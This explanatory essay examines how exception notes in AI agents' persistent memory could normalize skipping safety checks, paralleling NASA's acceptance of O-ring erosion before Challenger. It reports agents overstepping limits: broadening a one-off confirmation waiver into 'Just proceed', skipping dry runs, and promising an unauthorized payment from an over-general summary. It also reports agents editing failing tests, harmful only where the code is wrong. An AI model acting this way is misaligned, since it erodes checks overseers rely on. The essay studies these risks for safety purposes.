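# Exception notes in AI agent memory and the normalization of deviance

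## How AI agents store lessons, and what an exception note is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks, often over many steps, by calling tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database. The model itself retains nothing between sessions, so developers give many agents a persistent memory, which is text or code that the agent saves in one session and receives again in later ones. An agent may save an exception note, which records that it set aside a rule or check on some occasion and that this was allowed or did no harm. Such a note may well be true and useful, but an agent that keeps rereading its own record of harmless departures from a standard might come to treat such departures as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about NASA before the Challenger accident of 1986, called this process in groups the normalization of deviance.

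### The memory cycle

Agent memories differ a good deal in form, but most run on the same cycle. The agent acts, gets feedback, writes a note and stores it; on some later task it retrieves the note and acts again. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this down formally. A finished task leaves a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent saw and did, together with feedback r on how it went. The system condenses each pair (τ, r) into a short entry E and adds it to the memory M = {E₁, …, Eₙ}. When a new task x arrives, a retrieval step selects the entries that look relevant, written M(x), and puts them in front of the model along with the task. The model's output is then

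y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

where π_θ stands for the model and θ for its weights, the numbers that training has fixed.

The agent's weights stay the same, and it learns only by changing what it will later read. Learning this way takes few resources and is easy to undo, since anyone with access can delete an entry. But one sentence in a notes file can also change what the agent does next month. Old entries shape the run from which the agent writes its next entry, so a later note is never quite an independent observation.

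Zhao and colleagues distinguish an offline setting, where developers extract the entries from a fixed set of past tasks and then freeze the memory, from an online setting, where the memory keeps changing while the agent works. Exception notes belong mostly to the online setting, because an agent encounters reasons to skip something during real work.

### Lessons, skills and workflows

The designs of two systems from 2023 set the pattern for later work, though the systems and the models they ran on are now outdated.

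In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote itself a lesson after a failed attempt and read it before trying again. In one test, set in a simulated household described in text, the agent was told to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then went to desk 2 and tried twice to switch on a lamp that was not there. Its note recorded that the lamp was on desk 1 and that the agent would go there first next time. The second attempt succeeded within a few steps. The memory held at most one to three such notes, and the agent used them only to retry the task that had produced them. It therefore had little opportunity to apply a note outside its scope, meaning the situations in which a permission or procedure is warranted.

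A skill library stores procedures that worked, for use on other tasks. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built one for an agent playing the computer game Minecraft. The model GPT-4 wrote a short program for each task, ran it, read the error messages and revised it. The program entered the library only if a second instance of GPT-4 judged that it had achieved the task. Typical entries are craftStoneShovel() and combatZombieWithSword(). For a new task, the system retrieved the five programs whose descriptions most closely matched a description of the situation. The researchers instructed the model to make each function "generic and reusable" because later programs would build on it.

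Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, pursued the same goal for agents that use websites. Their system takes runs that an evaluator model judged successful and extracts the routines likely to recur. For example, it extracts the smaller routine of searching for a product from a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon and have it delivered, and replaces "dry cat food" with the placeholder "{product-name}". One stored workflow, search_and_sort, has four steps: type the search term, press Go, open the sorting menu, and choose an option. Workflows also build on one another, so "find a place by its name" later provides the first steps of a routine for finding the place's zip code.

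Removing particulars has a drawback, and the same paper contains a small example. The researchers tried turning whole workflows into single actions that the agent could call. When a user books a flight and enters "New York", the site often lists nearby airports, and someone has to choose one. A fixed booking sequence skips this choice because it doesn't check the intermediate page.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores even more abstract entries. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content, and it states a strategy instead of listing clicks as a workflow does. The system draws at most three entries from each run, whether the run failed or succeeded, and is instructed to write lessons that hold across tasks and are not tied to a particular website or query. In one case, a user wanted the date of their first purchase on a shopping site. The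 agent without memory gave the latest date in the "Recent Orders" table. With a stored hint to look through the full order history, the agent found the right date.

In ReasoningBank, the feedback comes from the same model that powers the agent, which judges each run without human marking. On a set of shopping tasks, its verdicts matched the true outcome 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that the agent's success rate barely changed when they simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, so this is good enough for getting tasks done. But the judge is instructed to assess whether the agent achieved what the user wanted and took enough steps to support the answer, not whether it followed any rules along the way. A run that skipped a required check and still delivered would count as a success, and its lesson would enter the memory like any other.

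Stores of this kind fill up. Ouyang and colleagues appended new entries and left merging and forgetting to later work. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), a paper on training agents to consolidate their memory offline, contrasts Agent Workflow Memory, which grows with the variety of routines and stays compact, with ReasoningBank, which grows quickly with experience and makes the agent's inputs longer. This growth has led to interest in consolidation, in which a process goes over the notes between tasks, merges those that overlap and rewrites them more briefly.

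### Notes in plain files

Some agents in everyday use in 2026 have much simpler memory systems. They keep their notes in ordinary text files, which they read and edit directly, with no search step or automatic summary. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in OpenClaw and similar agents, which run inside a user's own computing environment with access to files, passwords and outside services. In the paper's illustration, a developer's assistant writes a script to check the health of a service and saves a note on how to run it. When the user asks for the health check in a later session, the agent finds the note and exposes login credentials by following it.

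Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, works similarly. Anthropic's documentation page on its memory, *How Claude remembers your project*, describes two kinds of file that carry knowledge between sessions. Users write instructions in files named CLAUDE.md. Claude writes the other kind, called auto memory, which holds build commands, debugging insights and preferences it has picked up from corrections. Claude saves information there when it looks useful for a future conversation. Auto memory is on by default. Each code repository has its own store, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it load at the start of every session.

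An entry near the top of the file reaches the model every time, whether or not it is relevant to the day's task. This largely removes the retrieval step that might have kept an exception note about test data out of a production job. Both sorts of file also count as "context, not enforced configuration", so the model treats the user's rules and the agent's own notes as text to consider. To block an action whatever Claude decides, the user has to set up a hook, a small program that runs before the tool does. Anthropic warns users that if two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

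### Three kinds of exception note

Strictly speaking, an exception note concerns one occasion, while a standing rule is a note worded to apply to all future sessions. A few words can make the difference, and the purpose of a memory favors the standing rule, because a note about a single occasion is of little use later. Exception notes also differ in what they are based on.

A permission is based on something the user said. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting a stale to-do file or revoking an unused development token. The first time an agent stopped to ask for confirmation, the scripted user told it not to bother. One agent, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, then noted that the user does "not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions" and added "Just proceed." The user had waived confirmation,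 but how far the waiver extended was unclear, and the agent recorded it as a broad one.

A workaround that succeeded is justified by the facts of the case. In another experiment by the same team, an agent found a software test failing. The code under test was correct and locked against changes, and the test was out of date, so updating the test was the proper repair. Ordinarily, programmers treat a failing test as a sign that the code is wrong, and editing the test until it passes is a familiar way to cheat. After several such repairs, an agent would often record something like "solution.py is frozen; when a test disagrees, update the test." This fits the definition less neatly than a permission does, because the agent broke no explicit rule, but the note does allow something that would be a breach in most other places.

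When an agent skips a check and no harm follows, the outcome is the only evidence that skipping it was acceptable. Nobody approved the skip, and there is no repair to inspect. The check might have found nothing, or it might have found a fault that by chance caused no damage, which safety engineers call a near miss. The agent can't tell which from the good outcome alone. Liang and colleagues did not form notes from skipped checks, so the example of this kind has to be invented.

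An exception can also enter memory without a note. If an agent with a workflow memory skips a check and finishes its task, the extracted workflow will list the steps the agent took, without the check, and no entry will record that the agent set a rule aside. Such a workflow falls outside the definition of an exception note, though it could have the same effect.

All of these are honest records of ordinary work. Memory poisoning, in which attackers plant false entries in an agent's memory, is a different problem.

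### The dry-run example

In the invented case, an agent applies changes to a company's databases. Its instructions require a dry run before every change, which is a rehearsal that shows what the change would do without making it. The dry run takes 20 minutes. One day the agent skips it when altering a test table, and the change goes through cleanly. The agent writes "skipped, no problem" in its notes. Over the following weeks the notes grow long, and the agent tidies them into a memory that says "dry runs are rarely needed".

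The first note was true, but it already left out that the table was only a test table, which was the whole reason skipping the dry run carried little risk. The later sentence is a general claim that dry runs "rarely" catch something, with no mention of a particular table or occasion. The agent's only evidence for it is one case in which it skipped the dry run. The original rule is still in memory too. If this agent keeps its memory in files that load at the start of each session, the model will read both the rule and the sentence that undercuts it before it next works on a table, and that table may hold customers' payments.

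Memory systems do produce summaries that go beyond their sources in this way. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of an office assistant whose summarizer had processed two emails, one granting an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other granting a colleague £25,000. The summary described payments between those sums "for European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which was in neither email and which nobody had authorized.

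People who agree on the facts of the dry-run case may still disagree about what went wrong. Some think exceptions pile up into a norm: a single skipped rehearsal would matter little, but each harmless one makes the next easier, as Vaughan argued of NASA. Others blame the loss of the note's scope and give little weight to the number of notes. They think one entry without the words "test table" can do the damage. Still others think the danger is overstated, because memory on the whole makes agents better at their work and much of the alarming evidence comes from scenarios that researchers built to provoke failure. They disagree about whether many notes do more harm than one, what a record of harmless exceptions proves about the check, whether a person reading the notes would notice the change, and what keeps an exception from becoming a rule.

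## How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings before the Challenger accident

The view that exceptions gradually become the norm comes from the history of the O-rings, the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster joints. The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters to help lift it off the ground. Morton Thiokol built them, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. O-rings first came back damaged in 1981, and NASA kept flying the shuttle. On January 28, 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in Challenger's right booster, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. That year, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used documents and testimony to reconstruct the decisions made between the first damage and the accident.

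### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. The edge of one segment slid into a slot in the next, and two rubber O-rings closed the gap between them, with putty packed in front to protect the rings from heat. At ignition, pressure was supposed to push the primary O-ring into the gap and seal it. The secondary O-ring was a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch either ring.

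In 1977, engineers tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint's walls bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches, although Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint more tightly. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign. He then drafted two memos, which branch chief John Miller signed and sent in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned that hot gas could leak and cause a catastrophic failure. The Commission found no reply to either memo.

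NASA ranked parts by what would happen if they failed. In November 1980 it put the joint in category 1R, which meant that a total failure could destroy the shuttle but that a backup existed (the R stood for redundancy). According to the same entry, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. After further tests, Marshall dropped the R in December 1982. The joint now conflicted with a NASA requirement that shuttle systems be able to survive a failure, so the program needed a waiver, a formal decision to proceed without meeting a requirement. A headquarters official signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Glynn Lunney, who had approved the waiver as program manager, later testified that he had assumed the backup would work most of the time. Staff at Thiokol and Marshall kept writing "1R" in documents about the joint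 long after the change.

### The first damage and the first formal acceptance

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found on a ring from a joint between segments. Yet nobody raised it at the headquarters review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. Thiokol ran tests and concluded that holes in the putty had probably let a jet of gas reach the ring. Through the end of 1983, inspectors found damage or signs of heat on one other flight.

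The first recorded acceptance followed flight 41-B, which launched on February 3, 1984, and returned with damaged seals in two joints. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall gave it a tracking number. Engineers then calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure. Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, objected that Thiokol had not supplied data to justify its confidence in a damaged ring. Erosion was nevertheless recorded in the tracking entry as "not a constraint to future launches." After a review on March 30, headquarters approved the next flight, 41-C, while accepting that some erosion might occur. It launched on April 6, and two of its joints showed damage or signs of heat.

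In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes NASA's course as an "incremental descent into poor judgment" and finds a repeated sequence of five steps: a signal of potential danger appears, officials formally acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. In early 1984, the signal was the charred rings of 41-B. Officials acknowledged it in the problem report, and engineers reviewed the evidence by comparing 0.090 with 0.095 inches. Officials accepted the risk on March 30, and the shuttle launched a week later.

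In the next round, engineers compared the new damage with what they had accepted in the previous one. The original design allowed no erosion at all. A loss of 0.05 inches, which had been a surprise in 1981, was within the limit after March 1984. Each review needed to show only that the latest flight resembled earlier ones, so nobody had to propose lowering the standard. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program at the time of the accident, went through the files afterward and told the Commission that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it had never filed the anomaly reports that would have tracked the problem from flight to flight.

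### How the damage became routine

One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more common. After assembling a joint, technicians forced gas between the two rings to see whether they leaked. At low pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring, so engineers raised the test pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then to 200. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, and hot gas could reach the primary ring through them at ignition. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA told the Commission that they had known this but had kept the higher pressure because it proved that the primary ring could seal.

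Flight 41-B was the first to use the 200-pound test as standard in the joints between segments. Starting with that flight, 12 of the 15 flights before the Challenger accident came back with damage or signs of heat, compared with two of the eight earlier flights whose boosters NASA could inspect. The following table, from the Commission's flight list, covers all 14 flights with damage or signs of heat. Each shuttle had six case joints, which connected the booster segments, and two nozzle joints, which connected the boosters to their exhaust nozzles.

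| Flight | Launch date | Joint temperature (°F) | Case joints affected | Nozzle joints affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | Nov. 12, 1981 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| STS-6 | Apr. 4, 1983 | 67 | 0 | 2 |
| 41-B | Feb. 3, 1984 | 57 | 1 | 1 |
| 41-C | Apr. 6, 1984 | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| 41-D | Aug. 30, 1984 | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| 51-C | Jan. 24, 1985 | 53 | 2 | 2 |
| 51-D | Apr. 12, 1985 | 67 | 0 | 2 |
| 51-B | Apr. 29, 1985 | 75 | 0 | 2 |
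| 51-G | June 17, 1985 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| 51-F | July 29, 1985 | 81 | 0 | 1 |
| 51-I | Aug. 27, 1985 | 76 | 0 | 1 |
| 61-A | Oct. 30, 1985 | 75 | 2 | 1 |
| 61-B | Nov. 26, 1985 | 76 | 0 | 2 |
| 61-C | Jan. 12, 1986 | 58 | 1 | 2 |

### The cold launch of January 1985

Flight 51-C was the coldest launch up to then, with the joints at 53°F. In two case joints, gas blew past the primary ring before it sealed and left soot behind the ring. For the first time, a secondary ring also showed the effect of heat. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, considered this far more serious than earlier damage. A ring loses material much faster when gas flows around it while it is still sealing than after it has sealed.

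A week later Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, sent an urgent message asking for a recap of every case of O-ring erosion. Thiokol responded with its most detailed analysis yet. The company concluded that low temperature had made this kind of leak more likely and that it could happen again on the next flight, but that the condition was acceptable.

The analysis then went up through the Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that began with the contractor and ended at headquarters. Mulloy's briefing for the shuttle projects office ran to 18 pages and raised temperature as a concern. By the headquarters review on February 21, it had shrunk to one page that did not mention temperature. That page described the damage as an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the review for flight 41-C.

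The citation fit 51-C poorly, because the 1984 limit of 0.090 inches applied to rings that had sealed, and on 51-C gas had got past rings that had not sealed. Marshall had also officially stopped counting on redundancy two years earlier. But a headquarters official who read the page had little reason to reopen the question, because an earlier review appeared to have settled it. According to Aldrich, later reviews mentioned erosion, if at all, only as something that had happened again and was not a concern.

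Thiokol tested how well an O-ring stayed in contact with the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

### A launch constraint and six waivers

In June 1985, Thiokol found worse damage when it took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B. The primary ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090, and the secondary ring had lost 0.032 inches. In response, Mulloy and a Marshall committee imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, the constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or shown that it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger.

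Mulloy told the Commission that a constraint required reviewers to check whether the latest observations lay within their "experience base." They blamed the failed ring on a leak check at 100 pounds, a pressure at which the putty could have hidden a leak, and they tested later nozzles at 200 pounds. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the analysis had been wrong about the nozzle joint, its estimate for the case joints should have been suspect too. Mulloy replied that the case joints were already being tested at 200 pounds. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any Flight Readiness Review briefing.

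Some engineers still saw the damage as abnormal. On July 31 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's head of engineering in writing that the same failure in a case joint could kill people. On August 19 Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed NASA headquarters on every case of erosion to date. They recommended faster work on a fix and advised that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime.

In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol's Brian Russell gave 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although the company was still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that the closure was a clerical error and that it kept the constraint from coming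 up as an open item in Challenger's review.

### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. That evening, engineers and managers at Thiokol in Utah, at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida discussed the O-rings by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F.

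Lund's figure came from flight 51-C, the coldest launch so far and the one on which Boisjoly had seen the worst soot. The engineers who opposed the launch were therefore also treating past flights as the standard, since they set their limit at the lowest temperature at which NASA had already launched without an accident. Boisjoly told the Commission that the tests had made it possible to feel comfortable flying "under normal circumstances," meaning within the range of earlier experience.

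George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that flight 61-A had also leaked soot, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he could not put a number on the danger. The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

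Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that they were persuading no one. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then said that the company had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers concluded that the primary ring could lose three times as much material as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that if it failed to seal, the secondary ring would be in position. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official responsible for the decision, learned of the engineers' objections before the launch.

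The air temperature at launch was 36°F, and the Commission estimated that the failed part of the joint was at about 28°F. Cold rubber is slow to spring back, so the O-rings probably did not stay in contact with the metal as the joint opened.

### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan first studied the case as an example of organizational misconduct, which by her definition required broken rules. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts that she checked the three most controversial violations in the Commission's report against NASA's procedures and found that all three complied. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an Aerossurance article on Vaughan's book, gives waivers as an example of what the Commission misread, because NASA granted them through a formal process. Vaughan dropped the misconduct hypothesis and rebuilt the history of booster decisions from 1977 to 1985, using sources that included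 hearing transcripts, interviews and an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. She concluded that the disaster resulted from "mistake, not misconduct."

She traces the mistake to three causes. One is that the people working on the boosters developed their own culture, in which erosion was an acceptable risk. Every mission had anomalies, so another one was not alarming. In *System Effects*, a later chapter comparing NASA's two shuttle accidents, Vaughan writes that some warnings looked mixed at the time, because a damaged flight would be followed by a clean one and engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Others looked weak because the circumstances, such as the record cold of January 1985, seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage came so often that it seemed to show the joint was working as predicted, and each safe return strengthened that belief.

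Another cause was what Vaughan calls the culture of production. NASA depended on Congress for money every year and had to keep to its schedule, so engineers and managers had come to regard efficiency as part of good work. They stopped flights for defects that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay flights to fully study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Following every procedure also reassured them that they had done all they could.

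The remaining cause is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which the way an organization divides its work hides how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything. People throughout NASA knew about the erosion, but senior reviewers depended on the booster group for both the data and their interpretation. At the Flight Readiness Review, they therefore ratified the group's judgment when they should have challenged it. NASA had cut its safety staff, who could not run their own tests. The Commission noted that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call on January 27.

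According to this explanation, records played a large part in the accident. Reviewers relied on a document that quantified the acceptable damage, and on later documents that cited it, rather than on memory or a vague sense that erosion was harmless. The later documents repeated the numbers more reliably than the assumptions behind them. Records could also have helped prevent the accident, since the same files held the cold-weather tests and the warnings of 1977 to 1979.

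### Feynman on slipping criteria

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's standards for certifying flights often showed "a gradually decreasing strictness." When a flight survived a risk, officials treated that as a reason to take the risk again. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

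Feynman also rejected officials' claim of a "safety factor of three", which they based on erosion having gone only a third as deep as the rings could stand. Engineers design a bridge to carry more than its expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. Erosion likewise showed that engineers did not understand the joint, so they could not infer from shallow damage on one flight that the next would be no worse.

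The shuttle's main engines, which had no part in the accident, had a similar history. NASA seems to have begun by requiring two sample engines to run without failure for twice the period it was certifying. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA limited blades of that type to 1,375 seconds at full power. Inspectors had found the earliest cracks at that running time, so the twofold margin had disappeared. Officials then argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

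Feynman did not find that repeated success had lowered standards for the shuttle's flight software, as it had for the O-rings. An independent group tested each program as if it were a customer receiving the finished product, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. But Feynman noted that some managers wanted to cut back these tests because they so rarely found errors.

### Did managers override the engineers?

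The Commission puts more of the blame on individuals than Vaughan does. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer." *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the charge that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, but failed to tell senior officials or to act promptly.

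The testimony about the night before the launch supports much of this. Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favor of launching and that Thiokol had to prove the launch unsafe, the reverse of a normal review. Lund agreed, saying that the company had looked for proof that the motor would fail and could not find it. Mulloy acknowledged saying something about not being able to launch until April, but Mason denied that such remarks had much effect on the decision.

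Vaughan argues that schedule pressure had already shaped what managers and engineers regarded as reasonable, so they could keep the schedule without knowingly taking a risk or breaking a rule. The case for delay was also weak by NASA's standards, because the engineers could not quantify it and evidence from one warm flight counted against it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, which looks back on Vaughan's work, likewise reports that the engineers lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers.

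Her account is most convincing on the years before 1986, when Thiokol's own engineers helped write the arguments for accepting erosion. Her claim that everyone followed the rules is less convincing. As the Commission pointed out, NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program office in Houston, which apparently never learned of this one. Mulloy maintained that the dispute on the eve of the launch could be settled at Marshall's level and required no waiver. He may have read the procedures honestly, but that reading was also convenient for him. The two accounts are largely compatible. Years of accepted damage can explain why the engineers' warning seemed weak, and customer pressure can explain why Thiokol withdrew it within half an hour.

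### Columbia

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck it. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and engineers had accepted it much as they had accepted O-ring erosion, despite the reforms NASA made after Challenger. A few days after the accident, program manager Ron Dittemore held up a piece of foam and discounted it as the probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan reports that the accident investigation board compared its evidence with her findings on Challenger and saw few differences. She worked on the board's staff, so its agreement does not independently test her theory, but the long record of foam strikes does not depend on her interpretation.

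## The view that exceptions pile up into a norm

Applied to an AI agent, Vaughan's theory predicts a gradual change that no single note would reveal. Suppose the agent in the dry-run example reads its first note before a similar job, skips the dry run again and writes another note. Later it condenses the notes into a general statement, which new sessions start from. Every note may be true and every skip may look reasonable by itself, but the harm comes from each skip making the next one more likely.

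An agent may be more exposed to this than NASA was in one respect, because it has only its notes. A Thiokol engineer who reread an old risk assessment could also remember the argument behind it. If an agent leaves a doubt out of its notes, that doubt is lost unless the model happens to produce it again.

### How one skip could lead to the next

The loop begins because agents record exceptions more readily than routine work. An agent that skips a dry run can note that this saved 20 minutes, but nothing about a dry run that finds no fault seems worth recording. Designers have good reason to encourage this selectivity, because notes on routine work would soon crowd out everything else.

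*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, a memory system in which a model reduces the record of each finished piece of work to results and lessons. The model keeps informative failures and discards how the agent found its facts. Another component later condenses old material again, so experience the agent doesn't use becomes steadily more abstract. The record of an uneventful dry run could easily be lost, while the record of skipping one could survive if the skip looked like a useful shortcut. Zeng and colleagues did not test this, however, and Hippocam keeps the original messages, which the agent can look up.

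Other systems record skips and checks more evenly. Agent Workflow Memory extracts routines from successful runs, so a run that included the check could produce a workflow that includes it. The claim that agents note skips more often than checks is therefore an inference from how some memory systems select what to store, and the rest of the argument depends heavily on it.

There is better evidence that a stored record shapes what an agent does on a similar task. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents: one answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks as examples. The more the new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output.

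This held for mistakes too. The agent copied a wrong answer, the system saved the copy, and the system retrieved it for later tasks. When the system saved every result, the hospital agent got 13.0% of questions right, versus 16.9% with a fixed set of 100 examples. Accuracy rose to 38.9% when the system saved only results that matched the correct answer. Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model now well out of date, but two larger models of the time showed the same copying.

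So Xiong and colleagues observed the whole loop for errors but not for skipped checks. Their remedy would probably not work on those, because a filter for correct results, like ReasoningBank's judge, would let through a skipped check that did no harm.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether unsafe shortcuts build on one another. It gives models a memory that mixes sound entries with misleading ones, poses three related tasks in turn, and saves the model's response after each. In some runs, a simulated user also criticizes safe but laborious responses and praises shortcuts. The table gives the share of unsafe responses from one model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

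| Type of task | Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with tools | Praise for shortcuts | 73.5% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| Work with tools | None | 75.9% | 86.7% | 84.3% |
| Answering questions | Praise for shortcuts | 85.0% | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| Answering questions | None | 84.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

Without the praise, saving responses did not reliably make this model less safe, and on the question-answering tasks the model became slightly safer. The memory also contained the misleading entries from the start, so the benchmark measures how a bad memory gets worse and doesn't show how often a good one turns bad. Still, an agent in ordinary use might get something like this praise even without a biased user, since a job that finishes 20 minutes early looks more successful.

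The next step is merging the notes, which current products already do. OpenAI's *Memories*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, lists separate settings for the model that extracts memories from each conversation and the model that consolidates them. In *Auto-Dreamer*, a merged entry most often drew on five earlier ones. Where notes contradicted each other, the consolidator dropped them and wrote a more general rule. This helped the agent in the paper's example, where some of the notes were wrong. If the notes were about dry runs, it could do harm by removing the entry about one that had caught a fault.

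Repeatedly rewriting notes can do damage even when they rest on good evidence. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had a model write lessons from the correct solutions. GPT-5.4 still solved every puzzle when the model consolidated all the solutions in one pass, but accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round when the model updated the lessons after each puzzle. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the rewriting must have caused the loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that "early abstractions can anchor later rewrites", which would give the first exception note more influence than its evidence justifies. They measured task success, though, not whether agents followed safety rules.

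The change from exception to general rule may not have to be gradual. Liang and colleagues found that agents often wrote a standing rule after a single permission.

Products such as Anthropic's Claude Code load the notes automatically, so later sessions start with the tidied version. The claim that tidying drops the doubts is again an inference, though the invented dry-run example shows how it could happen.

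### A small model of the loop

A toy model shows how much depends on what the agent writes down. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real agent. Treat the memory as an urn that starts with 1 ball marked "skip" and 19 marked "check". Before each task the agent draws a ball at random, acts on it and puts it back. Suppose that every skip ends harmlessly and adds another "skip" ball, and that a dry run adds nothing. After k skips, the chance of skipping the next dry run is

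p = (1 + k) / (20 + k)

The chance starts at 1 in 20, or 5%, so the first skip takes 20 tasks on average. The second takes another 10.5 and the third another 7.3. After 18 skips the urn holds 19 balls of each kind and the chance has reached 50%. Adding up the average waits gives

20/1 + 21/2 + 22/3 + … + 37/18 ≈ 84 tasks

The first nine skips happen over about 63 of these tasks, and the next nine happen over just under 22. Anyone who watched only the first 20 or 30 tasks would have little reason to worry.

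If every dry run adds a "check" ball as well, the agent still copies its past, and a skip still makes the next skip a little more likely. But dry runs are far more common at the start, and on average the balls they add exactly offset the effect of the skips, so the expected share of "skip" balls stays at 5% however long the agent works. Individual urns vary. In the long run, about one in seven settles above 10%, but only about two in a million settle above 50%.

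The general case lies between these two. Let the agent record a skip with probability a and a dry run with probability b. If the urn holds N balls and a share p of them are marked "skip", one more task changes that share on average by

(a − b) · p(1 − p) / (N + 1)

When the agent is equally likely to record skips and dry runs, the share of skips stays the same on average. It tends to rise when the agent is more likely to record skips, and to fall when the agent is more likely to record dry runs. One-sided recording therefore causes the drift, which copying past behavior alone would not produce.

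The model makes the strong assumptions that all tasks are alike, all notes carry the same weight, nobody deletes a note, and the agent skips in exact proportion to what its memory holds. The 19 "check" balls stand for whatever initially keeps the agent to the rule, such as its instructions and training, and nobody knows how many notes those are worth. An urn with 10 "skip" balls and 190 "check" balls also starts at 5%, but it takes 180 skips and about 750 tasks to reach 50%. The drift never starts if the written rule outweighs any number of notes.

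The model also leaves out tidying, which could reduce or increase the notes' influence on the agent. Merging ten notes into one takes nine balls out of the urn, but the remaining note may be a sentence like "dry runs are rarely needed", which could influence the agent more than the original ten did.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues tested a rough counterpart to two-sided recording in real agents. Agents that had stored experience only from harmless tasks became more willing to carry out harmful ones. The researchers traced this to the entries, which described how to get things done but not when to hold back. Adding records of refusals reduced this effect, but it also made the agents refuse some harmless requests. Refusing a request is not the same as running a check, but the result fits the model's prediction that the mix of records matters.

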